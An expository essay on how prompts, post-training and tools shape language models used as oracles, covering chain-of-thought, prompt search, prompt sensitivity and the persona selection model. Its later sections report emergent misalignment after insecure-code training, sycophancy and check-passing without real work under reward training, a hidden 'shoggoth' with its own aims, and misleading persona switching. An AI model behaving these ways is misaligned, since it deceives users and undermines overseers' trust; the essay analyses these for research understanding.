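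In 2020, the benefit of retrieval seemed to depend on how much the model had already learned. On Natural Questions, a retrieval system trained for the task scored 44.5%, while GPT-3, without retrieval, scored 29.9%. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 71.2% and the retrieval system 68.0%. The two systems differed in much besides retrieval, so the comparison is only suggestive. Supplying the relevant passage did not guarantee a good answer either. Given the passage and several examples, GPT-3 scored 85.0 out of 100 on CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, but 36.5 on DROP, where many questions require counting or arithmetic.

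In *GEPA* (2025), Agrawal, Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o write code for an unusual type of AMD processor that training data rarely covers, with up to ten attempts to correct its mistakes. The code used 4.25% of the chip's vector-processing capacity on average, and 16.33% when the prompt included passages from technical manuals. Much stronger models should also gain from this kind of help, because no model can have learned a private letter or this morning's news from its training data. When a prompt supplies a source, the answer also depends on whether that source is right.

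### Reasoning before the answer

A request for reasoning asks for the steps first:

> Who was the British prime minister when the Titanic sank? Work out the date of the sinking, then who held office on that date, and give the name at the end.

A likely continuation states that the ship sank in April 1912 and that Asquith held office from 1908 to 1916, then gives the name. Researchers call this chain-of-thought prompting. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Wei and colleagues introduced it in 2022 using examples with worked steps, and Kojima and colleagues then found that adding "Let's think step by step" improved results on many benchmarks, though often by less than tailored examples did. In the early experiments, only models with around 100 billion parameters benefited, while smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps.

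The reasoning has to come before the answer because the model computes each token's probability only from the text that precedes it. If the answer comes first, no later sentence can change it. The model then writes the explanation as a continuation of text that includes the answer, and text that follows a stated answer usually defends it.

Pushkin and colleagues give an example of this. In their problem, someone adds 10 litres of orange drink, two-thirds water, to 15 litres of pineapple drink, three-fifths water, but spills one litre of the orange drink while doing so. The mixture contains 9 × 2/3 + 15 × 3/5 = 15 litres of water. Llama 3.1 8B began its reply with "16 liters", then calculated the correct total of 15, subtracted the spilled litre a second time, and kept going until it got back to 16. Mathstral wrote the steps first and ended with 15.

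Written steps also give the network more computation. It performs a fixed number of operations for each token, so a hard problem may need more than it can do before writing a single word. A standard example is parity, which is whether a string of digits contains an odd or even number of ones. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, cannot compute parity for strings of every length if they must answer at once. The task is easy with written steps because the model can keep a running tally. For 1011 it writes "odd, odd, even, odd", and each word depends only on the previous word and the next digit.

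But asking for reasoning now helps less than it did. The second *Prompting Science* report found that it brought modest average improvements in non-reasoning models but made their answers more variable. Reasoning models improved only marginally and took 20% to 80% longer. In Pushkin and colleagues' comparison, "Let's think step by step" added 14.1 points for Llama, which tended to answer first, and only 2.3 for each of the other two models.

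Reasoning still helps. Ariel and colleagues show that most earlier studies compared a request for reasoning with a request for the answer alone, and that many models reason in both cases. They therefore added a third condition, in which they forced a direct answer by writing its opening into the reply themselves and stopping the model after 16 tokens. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off scored 2.7 points higher when asked to reason than when asked for the answer alone, and 16.0 points higher than when forced to answer directly.

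The length of the model's answers roughly predicts this difference. When asked for only the final answer, Qwen4-Max still wrote more than 16 tokens for 79% of the problems. If those long answers already benefit from reasoning, only the other 21% can improve, so the expected gain is 0.21 × 16.0, or 3.4 points, which is close to the measured 2.7. Some long answers only restated the question, so length overstates how often models reason, but all 80 long answers sampled from this model contained a real reasoning step.

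Models trained to reason gain little from being asked to reason step by step, because reinforcement learning has already made them likely to begin a reply with a chain of steps. Users can no longer switch off reasoning in the current flagship models of three leading developers.

Asking for reasoning may help less with factual questions like the *Titanic* one. HotpotQA questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, and when Ariel and colleagues supplied the passages, the median gain from asking for reasoning was only 0.7 points.

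### A fixed answer format

Finally, a user can specify the form of the answer:

> Who was the British prime minister when the Titanic sank? Explain your reasoning, then write a last line containing only the surname.

A format instruction makes the model more likely to write its answer in one particular way, so that a reader or a program can find it. It can raise scores greatly even when the answers are no better. When Pushkin and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 one worked example and searched its output for the dataset's answer marker, it scored 3.0%. With the same prompt, it scored 86.9% when they instead asked it to restate its final answer as a number. When they added an explicit format instruction, both methods gave about 83%. The instruction made Qwen's answers readable to the program but seems to have lowered its real accuracy by 2 to 5 points, depending on the number of examples. The other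 two models showed no consistent loss.

Format problems persist in newer models. Ariel and colleagues tested a 125-billion-parameter Qwen model that omitted the requested answer box in 81% of its direct replies to GSM8K problems. A strict grader would have marked all of those replies wrong. The order of the fields also matters. If the answer field comes before the explanation field, the model has to answer before it has written any steps, unless it has already reasoned elsewhere.

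### Letting a program search for the prompt

A developer who has a set of questions with known answers can let a program look for a good prompt. Most such programs repeat the same loop:

1. Propose one or more new prompts.
2. Run the model with each prompt on the example questions and score the answers.
3. Keep the best prompts and revise them.

Automatic methods for finding prompts differ mainly in how they propose candidates. AutoPrompt, from 2020, uses the model's gradients to estimate which token swaps in the prompt would make the right answers more probable, so it needs access to the model's parameters. APE, from 2022, has a language model suggest instructions that would explain a set of solved examples. OPRO, from 2023, gives a language model the earlier prompts with their scores and asks for a better one.

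GEPA, a program by Agrawal and colleagues, gives the model that revises the prompt more information. It runs a prompt on a few tasks and records the model's reasoning, the score and any written feedback, such as the error message from failed code. A language model reads this record, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new version does better on the same tasks, GEPA adds it to a pool and tests it on a separate validation set. GEPA picks the next prompt to revise from all those that hold the top score on at least one validation task, rather than always taking the one with the best average, which preserves different good ideas. On four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised the average score by 12.4 points with this rule, compared with 6.1 when it always revised the current best prompt.

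One of the starting prompts told a model only to produce a search query from a question and a summary of the first document found. GEPA turned it into a page of advice. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question concerns the wider region, the query should name the region. These are the scores for GPT-4.1 Mini with the starting prompts, with MIPROv2 (an earlier program that searches for instructions and examples together) and with GEPA:

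| Task | Starting prompts | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, with document search | 38.0 | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| HoVer, checking claims against documents | 46.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| IFBench, following instructions | 47.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| PUPA, protecting private details | 78.6 | 83.4 | 94.5 |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 49.3 | 51.3 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.2 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
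| Average | 53.0 | 58.7 | 65.2 |

The gains are largest where the starting prompt left out most of what the task required, so they partly measure how incomplete those prompts were. They also seem to come from general advice rather than tricks for one model, since prompts that GEPA developed with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average to 62.0 when used unchanged.

GEPA also beat reinforcement learning on Qwen3 8B, averaging 54.9 against 48.9. It used at most 7,051 runs of the system per task, while reinforcement learning used 24,000. Reinforcement learning did better on AIME, with 38% against 32%. According to the paper, developers often use hundreds of thousands of runs for such training, so more runs might have changed the result.

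Automatic prompt search still involves people. A case study in *The Prompt Report* (2024) got its best results by combining automatic search with human revision. Someone also has to supply the scores, which limits how much search can help when a model is used as an oracle. A program can find a prompt that does well on questions with known answers, and a user can hope that it will do equally well on similar questions without them.

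### Which outputs a prompt can produce

Prompt search raises the question of whether there are outputs that no prompt can produce. Bhargava and colleagues borrow the concept of reachability from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system. For a fixed piece of text and a limit of k tokens, an output is reachable if some prompt of at most k tokens, placed before the text, makes that output the model's most probable continuation.

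"What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting" tested three models from 2023, with 7 to 40 billion parameters, on excerpts from Wikipedia. Prompts of up to ten tokens could make the actual next token the model's top choice at least 97% of the time. They could do the same for the 75 tokens the model itself considered most likely at least 85% of the time. For targets drawn from the whole vocabulary, the success rate was 46% on one of the smaller models. A few tokens were sometimes enough to turn one of the least likely continuations into the most likely. Among the targets reached, the prompt length required was almost unrelated to how improbable the token had been at first.

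These percentages are lower limits, because a failed search does not prove that no prompt exists. One of the models has a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10⁴⁸ ten-token prompts. With so many possible prompts and so few possible next tokens, it would be surprising if most tokens had no prompt that produced them.

Bhargava and colleagues also proved that some outputs are unreachable, at least for a single attention layer, the component through which tokens influence one another. The fixed text alone pushes the layer's output in some direction. Let d be the size of the part of that push that points away from the desired output. The desired output is unreachable if

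d > k × γ

where γ depends on the layer's parameters, the fixed text and the maximum size of the vectors that represent tokens. Doubling the permitted length of the prompt doubles the push that it can counteract. A full model stacks many such layers with other operations in between, and the theorem does not cover the whole stack.

Qiu and colleagues ask instead which tasks a prompt can specify. They prove that there is a single transformer of finite size that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. The prompt contains a program for a simple machine with two tapes. The transformer writes out the machine's steps one by one, and then the answer. If an ordinary Turing machine needs t steps, the transformer needs at most on the order of t log t. It needs to write out steps for the same reason that it needs them to compute parity. But Qiu and colleagues designed this transformer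 by hand and assumed exact arithmetic. The proof does not show that training produces such a network, or that anyone could find the right prompt for a trained one.

Because prompts are so powerful, getting a particular output from a model may be no evidence that it is true. A short prompt could probably make "Lloyd George" the top answer to the *Titanic* question, although he did not become prime minister until 1916. The strength of the evidence depends on how the user chose the prompt. Suppose a user chooses a prompt in advance, and it yields "Asquith" 90% of the time if Asquith is the right answer and 3% of the time if he is not. Seeing "Asquith" then multiplies the odds that he is the right answer by 30. If the user instead searches for a prompt that yields "Asquith", and such a search succeeds 97% of the time whether or not he is the right answer, the output leaves the odds unchanged.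 People carry out the same search by hand when they keep rewording a question until the reply matches what they already believed.

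## How much the answer depends on the wording

Prompt sensitivity is the degree to which a model's output changes with differences in wording or layout that don't affect the meaning of the request. For example, a model may give different figures for the boiling point of ethanol depending on whether the user asks politely, abruptly or in the style of an exam. The term excludes techniques meant to improve the answer, such as asking for reasoning, and wordings that reveal the user's opinion.

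Some sensitivity to wording is natural in a text predictor, because the style of a question is evidence about its source. An oracle should ignore that evidence, since the true answer doesn't depend on the source.

### Two measures

Researchers can run a whole test once with each phrasing and compare the average scores, usually by their standard deviation or by the gap between best and worst. They can also count the single questions whose result changes. The two measures can disagree completely, as in this invented test of four questions:

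| Question | Phrasing A | Phrasing B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Wrong |
| 2 | Right | Right |
| 3 | Wrong | Right |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong |

Accuracy is 50% with both phrasings, so the spread is zero, even though the change in wording affected whether the model answered correctly on half of the questions. Average accuracy may be enough for comparing two models, but someone with a single question depends on the model getting that question right.

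### Formats and separators

Early studies mostly measured how much results varied with the prompt. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues varied only the format, such as separators, capital letters and spacing. They found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between equivalent formats, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), though a gap that large was not typical.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, varied only the character that separates the solved examples in a few-shot prompt. They tried 30 characters, such as commas and hash signs. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the gap between the best and worst character was 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. The researchers could put any of the three models in first place by choosing the character.

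GPT-4o scored 78.6% when "@" separated the examples in its prompt and 33.0% when "?" did. The question mark was an extreme case, since the model's average over all 30 characters was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. Larger size did not reduce the effect. On another test, the gap was 29.1 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 40 points for the 70-billion-parameter version. Telling the model which character separated the examples helped, and raised Qwen's MMLU score by 14.2 points.

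### Errors in the scoring

A score can drop just because the scoring program marks good answers wrong, as with the answer formats in the previous section. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this explains much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and the answer format but not the question. Where they could, they scored the models in two ways. One used rigid methods, which compared the probabilities of the listed options or extracted the answer by fixed rules. The other used a judge model, which checked whether each reply matched the correct answer.

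On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across prompt templates was 0.28 with rigid scoring and 0.005 with the judge. The ranking of four open models was also more consistent with the judge, and the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark whose scoring rules already recognised equivalent expressions, the spread was small with either method, which supports the explanation that rigid scoring causes much of the variation.

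Judge models are also sensitive to wording, however. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, reworded the judges' instructions. Averaged over five judges, agreement between ratings of correctness was 0.47 across wordings and 0.89 when an identical prompt was repeated, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But these judges rated answers from 1 to 5, which leaves more room for disagreement than a verdict of right or wrong, and the verdicts in the study by Hua and colleagues closely matched those of human annotators. The case against large swings in average accuracy therefore seems sound for the models tested in that study.

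Whether a model answers a single question correctly can depend on the template. The annotators marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, 68% of the mathematics problems and 52% of the questions from GPQA Diamond, the hard science test. Although Hua and colleagues read these figures as evidence of stability, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others on nearly half of the GPQA questions, and a person who asks once cannot tell whether their question is one of these.

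### Results on single questions

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how rewording questions affected 13 models' average accuracy and their results on individual questions. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five points. On TruthfulQA, a small Qwen3 model scored 16.9% both with the original wording and when the researchers took its most common result across wordings. Yet those two results fell into different categories (correct, incorrect or not attempted) on 23.1% of the questions, and the overall score stayed the same because gains and losses cancelled out.

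Random sampling could cause some changes of this kind, so a later study by the same group, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), separated its effect from that of wording. Four models answered questions from three benchmarks, with each question worded seven ways and asked five times per wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers were more likely to differ in whether they were correct if they came from different wordings than if they came from the same one. For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% for different wordings and 6.6% for the same wording.

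The share of questions whose answers change also depends on how many wordings researchers try. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) used about 20 variants of each problem. On average across eight open models and three benchmarks, the share of problems solved in at least one wording was 74.7 percentage points higher than the share solved in every wording. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original GSM8K problems but solved only 38.2% in every wording.

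One of those problems asks for the total thickness of four books. Phi-4 gave the correct answer, 188 mm, both when the request was very polite and when it addressed the reader as an artist. When another variant split the problem into a string of smaller questions, Phi-4 replied that there was not enough information. That variant changes more than the wording, and a language model rather than a person checked that the variants kept the same answer. Phi-4's low figure is also compatible with a modest failure rate per wording, because a model with an independent 95% chance of success on each of the 20 wordings would succeed on all of them only 0.95²⁰ = 36% of the time.

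If the failures came from a few bad phrasings, users could learn to avoid them. Sadrieh tested this on four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using a quantity called the interaction fraction:

interaction fraction = 1 − (gap between the best and worst phrasing on the whole dataset) / (average gap between the best and worst result on a single example)

The fraction is zero if one phrasing is best on every example and another is worst on every example. In the four-question test above, the gap on the whole dataset is 0 and the average gap on a single question is 0.5, so the fraction is 100%. It averaged 54% across 11 datasets, which means that more than half of the gap on single examples came from particular pairings of phrasing and example. This is not a share of the total variance, because the measure uses only the best and worst results. The fraction was lower in the larger models.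 For example, it was 66% in the smaller Qwen model and 41% in the larger one.

The effect of a phrasing can depend on the question. For example, a phrasing that makes a model more likely to answer "positive" improves its accuracy on favourable film reviews and reduces it on unfavourable ones, so its average accuracy may hardly change. This dependence also limits what prompt search can achieve, because the phrasing with the best average may not be the best for a particular question.

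Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for a cause inside the network. An image classifier tends to bring pictures of the same class closer together as it processes them. In the small language models they studied, prompts with the same meaning instead moved apart from layer to layer. If h is the internal state after a prompt, then to a first approximation

|change in log probability of the answer| ≤ (size of the gradient at h) × (distance between the two states)

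where the gradient measures how strongly the answer's log probability responds to small changes in h. A large upper limit does not prove that the change itself is large. A better piece of evidence is that sensitivity fell when the researchers forced the two states to coincide at a chosen layer.

### Current leading models

There is less evidence on the strongest models, and the most reassuring result comes from a test on which they score nearly 100%. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with three styles of instruction: the question alone, an expert role with a prescribed method, and a request for only the letter of the answer. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. Its error rates add up to 4.0%, so at most 4% of its answers can have switched between right and wrong. The same calculation gives limits of 5.4%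 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.3% for Claude Opus 4. But Ku did not reword the questions, and all three models date from 2025.

Answers change more with the wording on tests where the right answer is less clear-cut. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to label work tasks as exposed or not exposed to automation. Three rewordings of the instructions changed the label on 11% to 16% of 1,000 tasks. *AlienBench* (2026), a test with no right answers, asks models to invent a creature from another planet and scores its novelty. When words in the prompt were swapped for synonyms, such as "picture" for "imagine" and "organism" for "creature", GPT-6 Astra's average score ranged from 2.13 to 5.07 and Claude Opus 5.5's from 3.80 to 6.57. Each average covers only ten responses, so chance accounts for part of the variation.

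*Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) reports that light rewording also changed the set of websites GPT-5.4 cited for 25 of 30 queries. Repeating a query word for word might change the citations too, so the rewording may not account for all of these changes.

It is unclear whether written reasoning makes models' answers more consistent. In the earlier of the two studies by Faghih and colleagues, it improved both accuracy and consistency in Qwen3 models on average. In the later one, the share of MMLU questions that Qwen3 models answered correctly in every wording was 10.9 points lower with reasoning. Reasoning also did not protect GPT-5.4 from typing errors. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that simulated keyboard slips lowered the model's accuracy in thinking mode by 14.7 points on average, the largest drop of any leading system in the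 paper.

### Asking in several ways

A user can ask the same question in several phrasings and take the most common answer. If five versions of the *Titanic* question yield Asquith, Asquith, Lloyd George, Asquith and Balfour, the user accepts Asquith. If each phrasing has an independent 70% chance of getting the right answer, a majority of five is right 84% of the time. If the chance is 40% and the wrong answers all agree, the majority is right only 32% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy when the model usually gives the same wrong answer.

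In the earlier study by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1 solved 89.7% of GSM8K problems with an average wording, 93.6% by majority vote, and 94.0% with the benchmark's original wording. Results for the other models were much the same, with voting protecting against an unlucky wording but seldom beating the original.

Another version, which takes less compute, has the model write its own paraphrases and then give a single answer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, this raised the share of correct answers for six of seven models. But it made GPT-3.5 a worse oracle. The model declined to answer far less often, and its correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% while its wrong ones rose from 39.5% to 68.2%.

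Having several attempts at a question helps only if the user can pick out the right answer. On a test of tool use, Faghih and colleagues compared GPT-5.4-mini with a small Qwen3 model that had nearly the same average accuracy. When each question was worded five ways, GPT-5.4-mini scored 9.6 points higher on getting all five right but 6.8 points lower on getting at least one right. GPT-5.4-mini is therefore the better choice for someone who has to trust the reply, though someone who can run and check each result might prefer the Qwen model.

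### Correcting a bias towards certain answers

When the possible answers form a fixed list, a developer can measure how much a prompt biases the model towards each one. Zhao and colleagues introduced this method, contextual calibration, in 2021. As Sadrieh describes it, the developer replaces the real input with an empty one such as "N/A" and adjusts the probabilities until the options are equally likely.

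Suppose that a prompt for classifying film reviews gives these invented probabilities:

| Label | With "N/A" | With a real review | Real ÷ "N/A" | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Negative | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.33 | 0.61 |

The model favors "positive" even when "N/A" replaces the review. Dividing each answer's probability by its probability for "N/A", then rescaling the results to add up to one, changes the answer to "negative". The correction can therefore remove the effect of a slanted phrasing that helps on some reviews and hurts on others. But the developer has to repeat the measurement for each new prompt, "N/A" may have associations of its own, and an open question has no short list of answers to correct.

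The wording of the options can also bias the results. A tester can offset this by scoring several paraphrases of each option, but has to treat all the options alike. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that paraphrasing only the correct option inflated scores by 5 to 9 points.

### Training on paraphrases

Developers can instead train the model to give the same answer to different phrasings of a request. For example, the training data might pair one review with the instructions "Is this review positive?", "Did the critic like the film?" and "Classify the opinion below", each followed by the same answer.

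Sadrieh found that ordinary training on such data raised average accuracy but did not reliably make results on single examples more consistent, probably because the phrasings push the parameters in different directions. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, 57% of the parameters had at least two phrasings pushing in opposite directions. For each parameter, Sadrieh's method finds the direction with the greater total push and averages only the pushes in that direction. If three phrasings push a parameter by +3, +2 and −1, the ordinary average is 1.33, while this method gives 2.5. The method nearly halved the variance on single examples with little loss of accuracy, but only in the two smallest models, where training adjusted all the parameters.

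### Consistent and wrong

If a model gives two incompatible answers to the same question, at least one of them is wrong. We can conclude much less from agreement between its answers. On SimpleQA, Faghih and colleagues found that results varied between wordings on 4% of questions for Llama 3.1 8B and on 30% for GPT-4.1. But Llama looked stable mainly because it almost always declined to answer. It answered only 0.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 38.3% for GPT-4.1.

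Sadrieh deals with this by measuring variation only on examples that a model gets right in at least one phrasing. That requires an answer key, which a person with a real question does not have. Without one, agreement across rewordings is evidence that an answer is right only to the extent that right answers stay the same more often than wrong ones. If 80% of a model's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones stay the same through five rewordings, agreement multiplies the odds that the answer is right by four. But a popular myth may stay the same as often as a right answer does, in which case agreement does not change the odds.

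## What post-training and tools do to the classification

For questions about the world, a base model fails two of the four tests for an oracle: aiming at true answers and informing the asker. Post-training changes what developers reward, and tools change what happens to the text after the model produces it.

### From imitation to reward

Supervised fine-tuning still trains the model to predict text, but the text now consists of sample replies to requests. Careful answers become the likely continuation if the people who wrote the replies were careful, but the model also learns to repeat any myths they believed.

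In its simplest form, reinforcement learning replaces the pretraining objective with maximising the expected reward, E[r(x)], where x is a whole text and r(x) is its score. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the optimal model under this objective would write only the highest-scoring text. They call this distribution collapse, and it would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. A collapsed model would be a poor oracle for uncertain questions because its probabilities would no longer reflect any uncertainty.

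The usual remedy is the penalty for drifting away from the starting model, here written π₀:

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The model that maximises this quantity is

π\*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Substituting π\* into the objective turns it into

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term is the same for every model, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for the whole course of an agent's task instead of a single text.

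The solution has the same form as Bayes' rule. The starting model supplies the prior probabilities, and exp(r/β) acts as the evidence, much as solved examples do in a prompt. In the earlier health question, a base model gives the myth a probability of 0.6 and the truth 0.4. Suppose raters give a reward of 1 to the answer they favour and 0 to the other.

| Penalty strength β | Chance of the truth if raters favour the truth | Chance of the truth if raters favour the myth |
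|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | more than 0.99 | less than 0.01 |

Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with this penalty amounts to conditioning the original model on new evidence. But the evidence is only that raters liked a reply, so the training can make the model more likely to repeat a myth that raters like.

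The conditioning view also describes real models imperfectly. Its formula gives the best possible result, which a training run may not reach. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the view doesn't explain some experimental regularities, such as reward growing roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence.

A more serious problem is that the formula alone rules out very little. Any model π is the base model π₀ "conditioned" on the reward r(x) = β log(π(x)/π₀(x)), provided that π₀ gives some probability to everything π might write. Base models give at least a tiny probability to nearly any text, so almost any behaviour counts as conditioning. The label is informative only when the penalty keeps the new model close enough to the base model that what the base model learned about documents still determines most of what the new model writes. Hubinger and colleagues count fine-tuning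 with a penalty as a form of conditioning, but they are unsure whether prediction is the best framework for models trained on human ratings.

The source of the reward affects whether a model meets the test of choosing answers for their effects. Pre-training uses fixed documents, but a rating is a reader's reaction to the model's reply, so training on ratings favours replies that please the rater and can produce sycophancy. Flattery doesn't work on a program that checks a sum, although a model may still learn to pass the check without doing the task properly.

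Training with automatic checks also seems to make models depend less on the role a user assigns, as an oracle for mathematics should. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports that models trained with verifiable rewards were much less sensitive to such roles than models trained by supervised fine-tuning or by imitating another model.

### The Assistant as a character

According to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, a network learns during pre-training to simulate the people, fictional characters and AI systems in its documents, because it has to predict what they would write. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, which users mostly deal with. The idea builds on the simulator argument of janus and others, and adds a way to predict the side effects of training. If a network is trained to give a certain reply to a request, the Assistant should become more like the sort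 of character who would reply that way.

The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests. The models began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. A malicious programmer is more likely than a helpful one to slip security holes into code, so on this account the training made the Assistant more malicious in general. The account also suggests a remedy, which is to ask explicitly for insecure code in the training requests. Supplying it is then no sign of malice, and models trained on the same code with such requests did not become broadly harmful. This result supports the account over the theory that models simply absorb bad habits from bad code, which would predict the same harm in both cases.

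In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, without showing it any German replies. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it replied in German. The model had apparently learned a fact about a character and applied it when playing that character.

The evidence from everyday behaviour is weaker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology" when explaining why humans crave sugar. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Developers probably didn't train the models to say either thing, and both statements resemble things that people write. But a system that reproduced human phrases without having a stable character might produce the same sentences.

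Researchers have also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that strongly controls the harmful behaviour that narrow training can cause. The same pattern is active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that patterns for four character traits formed within the first 0.22% of OLMo 3's pre-training and could still largely steer the post-trained model. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that emotions were as easy to detect in the internal activity of base models as in post-trained ones. These results fit the view that post-training selects from what the model learned in pre-training. But Marks and colleagues warn that patterns carried over from pre-training may be easier for researchers to interpret, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

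Some mistakes don't resemble those of any character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its written reasoning that the sum was correct, but replied that it was incorrect, then apologised and reversed itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to portray the Assistant but combined contradictory beliefs about it. They may be right, but behaviour alone can hardly refute the theory if every mistake that no human would make counts as a poor portrayal of a good character.

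### A neutral engine or a hidden actor

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains, and they contrast two extreme views. In the first, the network is like an operating system or a simulation engine that runs the Assistant, and any goals belong to the character. In the second, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature from horror fiction, wearing the Assistant as a mask. It has its own aims and plays the part only while that serves them.

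They give two reasons to lean towards the engine: post-training may mostly draw out abilities that the model already has, and reusing the machinery for simulating characters is probably an easier way to fit the training data than developing a new kind of goal-directed behaviour. But networks trained from scratch by reinforcement learning have become superhuman at Go without imitating human games, so a network can pursue a goal without simulating a character. More reinforcement learning gives language models more opportunity to develop something similar. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that selecting a persona has worked well, but calls the theory an incomplete model of current and future AI behaviour.

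When Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if the request were part of a data file for a programming notebook, and wrote no poem. If the network had strong aims of its own, they would presumably show outside chats too, but here it looks like a base model.

The researchers also wrote a user message that promised one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant a probability problem, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. It also leaned towards the preferred task across 50 variations, including swapping which side meant which task. Its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

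The model gave a badly wrong forecast for a fair coin, and its error favoured the outcome that the Assistant would like. A model that was still a pure predictor would have no reason to favour either side, so Marks and colleagues consider it somewhat too strong to equate fine-tuning with conditioning. They suggest that the network may have acquired preferences or that the Assistant's traits may have leaked into text the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing, but the result doesn't show which.

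The picture we choose affects which part of the system could be an oracle. If the network is a neutral engine, it only predicts what the Assistant would write next, and the character answers the user. The character could then pass the tests if it were honest and the network had learned enough to portray someone well informed. If the network is a hidden actor, we can't classify the system by the character's honesty, because the network may choose the words for other reasons.

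A middle position is that the network has a simple mechanism for switching between characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to portray Alice lying. Or it could portray Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob truthfully says he doesn't know, so the user is misled even though neither character has lied.

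For this reason, the product is the right thing to test. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) considers whether the model, a running instance of it or a character is the best candidate for having a mind. An oracle doesn't need a mind, so a user can leave that question open. The user needs to know whether the replies on the screen are selected for truth, and a study of the character's personality answers only part of that.

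### The case for calling an assistant a genie

Much of what people type into an assistant is commands, such as "shorten this paragraph" or "write a cover letter." The assistant carries out each one and waits for the next, which matches Bostrom's description of a genie. On this reading, a question is also a command, to tell the user something. The assistant's training fits the description too, since the examples pair requests with responses and raters reward replies that do what the user wanted.

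One objection to calling an assistant a genie is that a genie acts on the world. The furniture maker's genie books a carrier for the crate, while an assistant without tools can only draft the booking email for someone else to send. Another objection is that only the Assistant obeys instructions, not the whole network. The network follows an instruction, such as the request for a cat poem, when the text is laid out as a chat, but may otherwise treat it as text to continue.

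An assistant without tools is therefore best described as a genie whose only power is writing. It does the work of an oracle when a user tells it to answer a question. But a user can also tell it to write an advertisement, which requires choosing words for their effect on the reader. A genie should do this on request, although an oracle never should. The same training has to support both jobs, and the assistant has to work out from the prompt which one the user wants.

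### How text becomes action

The loop that lets a model use tools can be written as a short program:

```
text = instructions + request
repeat:
    reply = the model's continuation of text
    if reply contains a command for a tool:
        result = run the command
        text = text + reply + result
    otherwise:
        show reply to the user and stop
```

Suppose the furniture maker asks such a system to send the crate from Porto to Oslo. The model's first continuation contains a command to look up prices. The program runs it and adds the prices to the text. The next continuation contains a command to book the cheapest carrier. The program runs that too, and the firm now owes money. The model only produced text in both steps, and the booking happened because a line of code in the program runs the model's commands. If a programmer changed that line to show the command to the user instead,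 the same model would only be giving advice.

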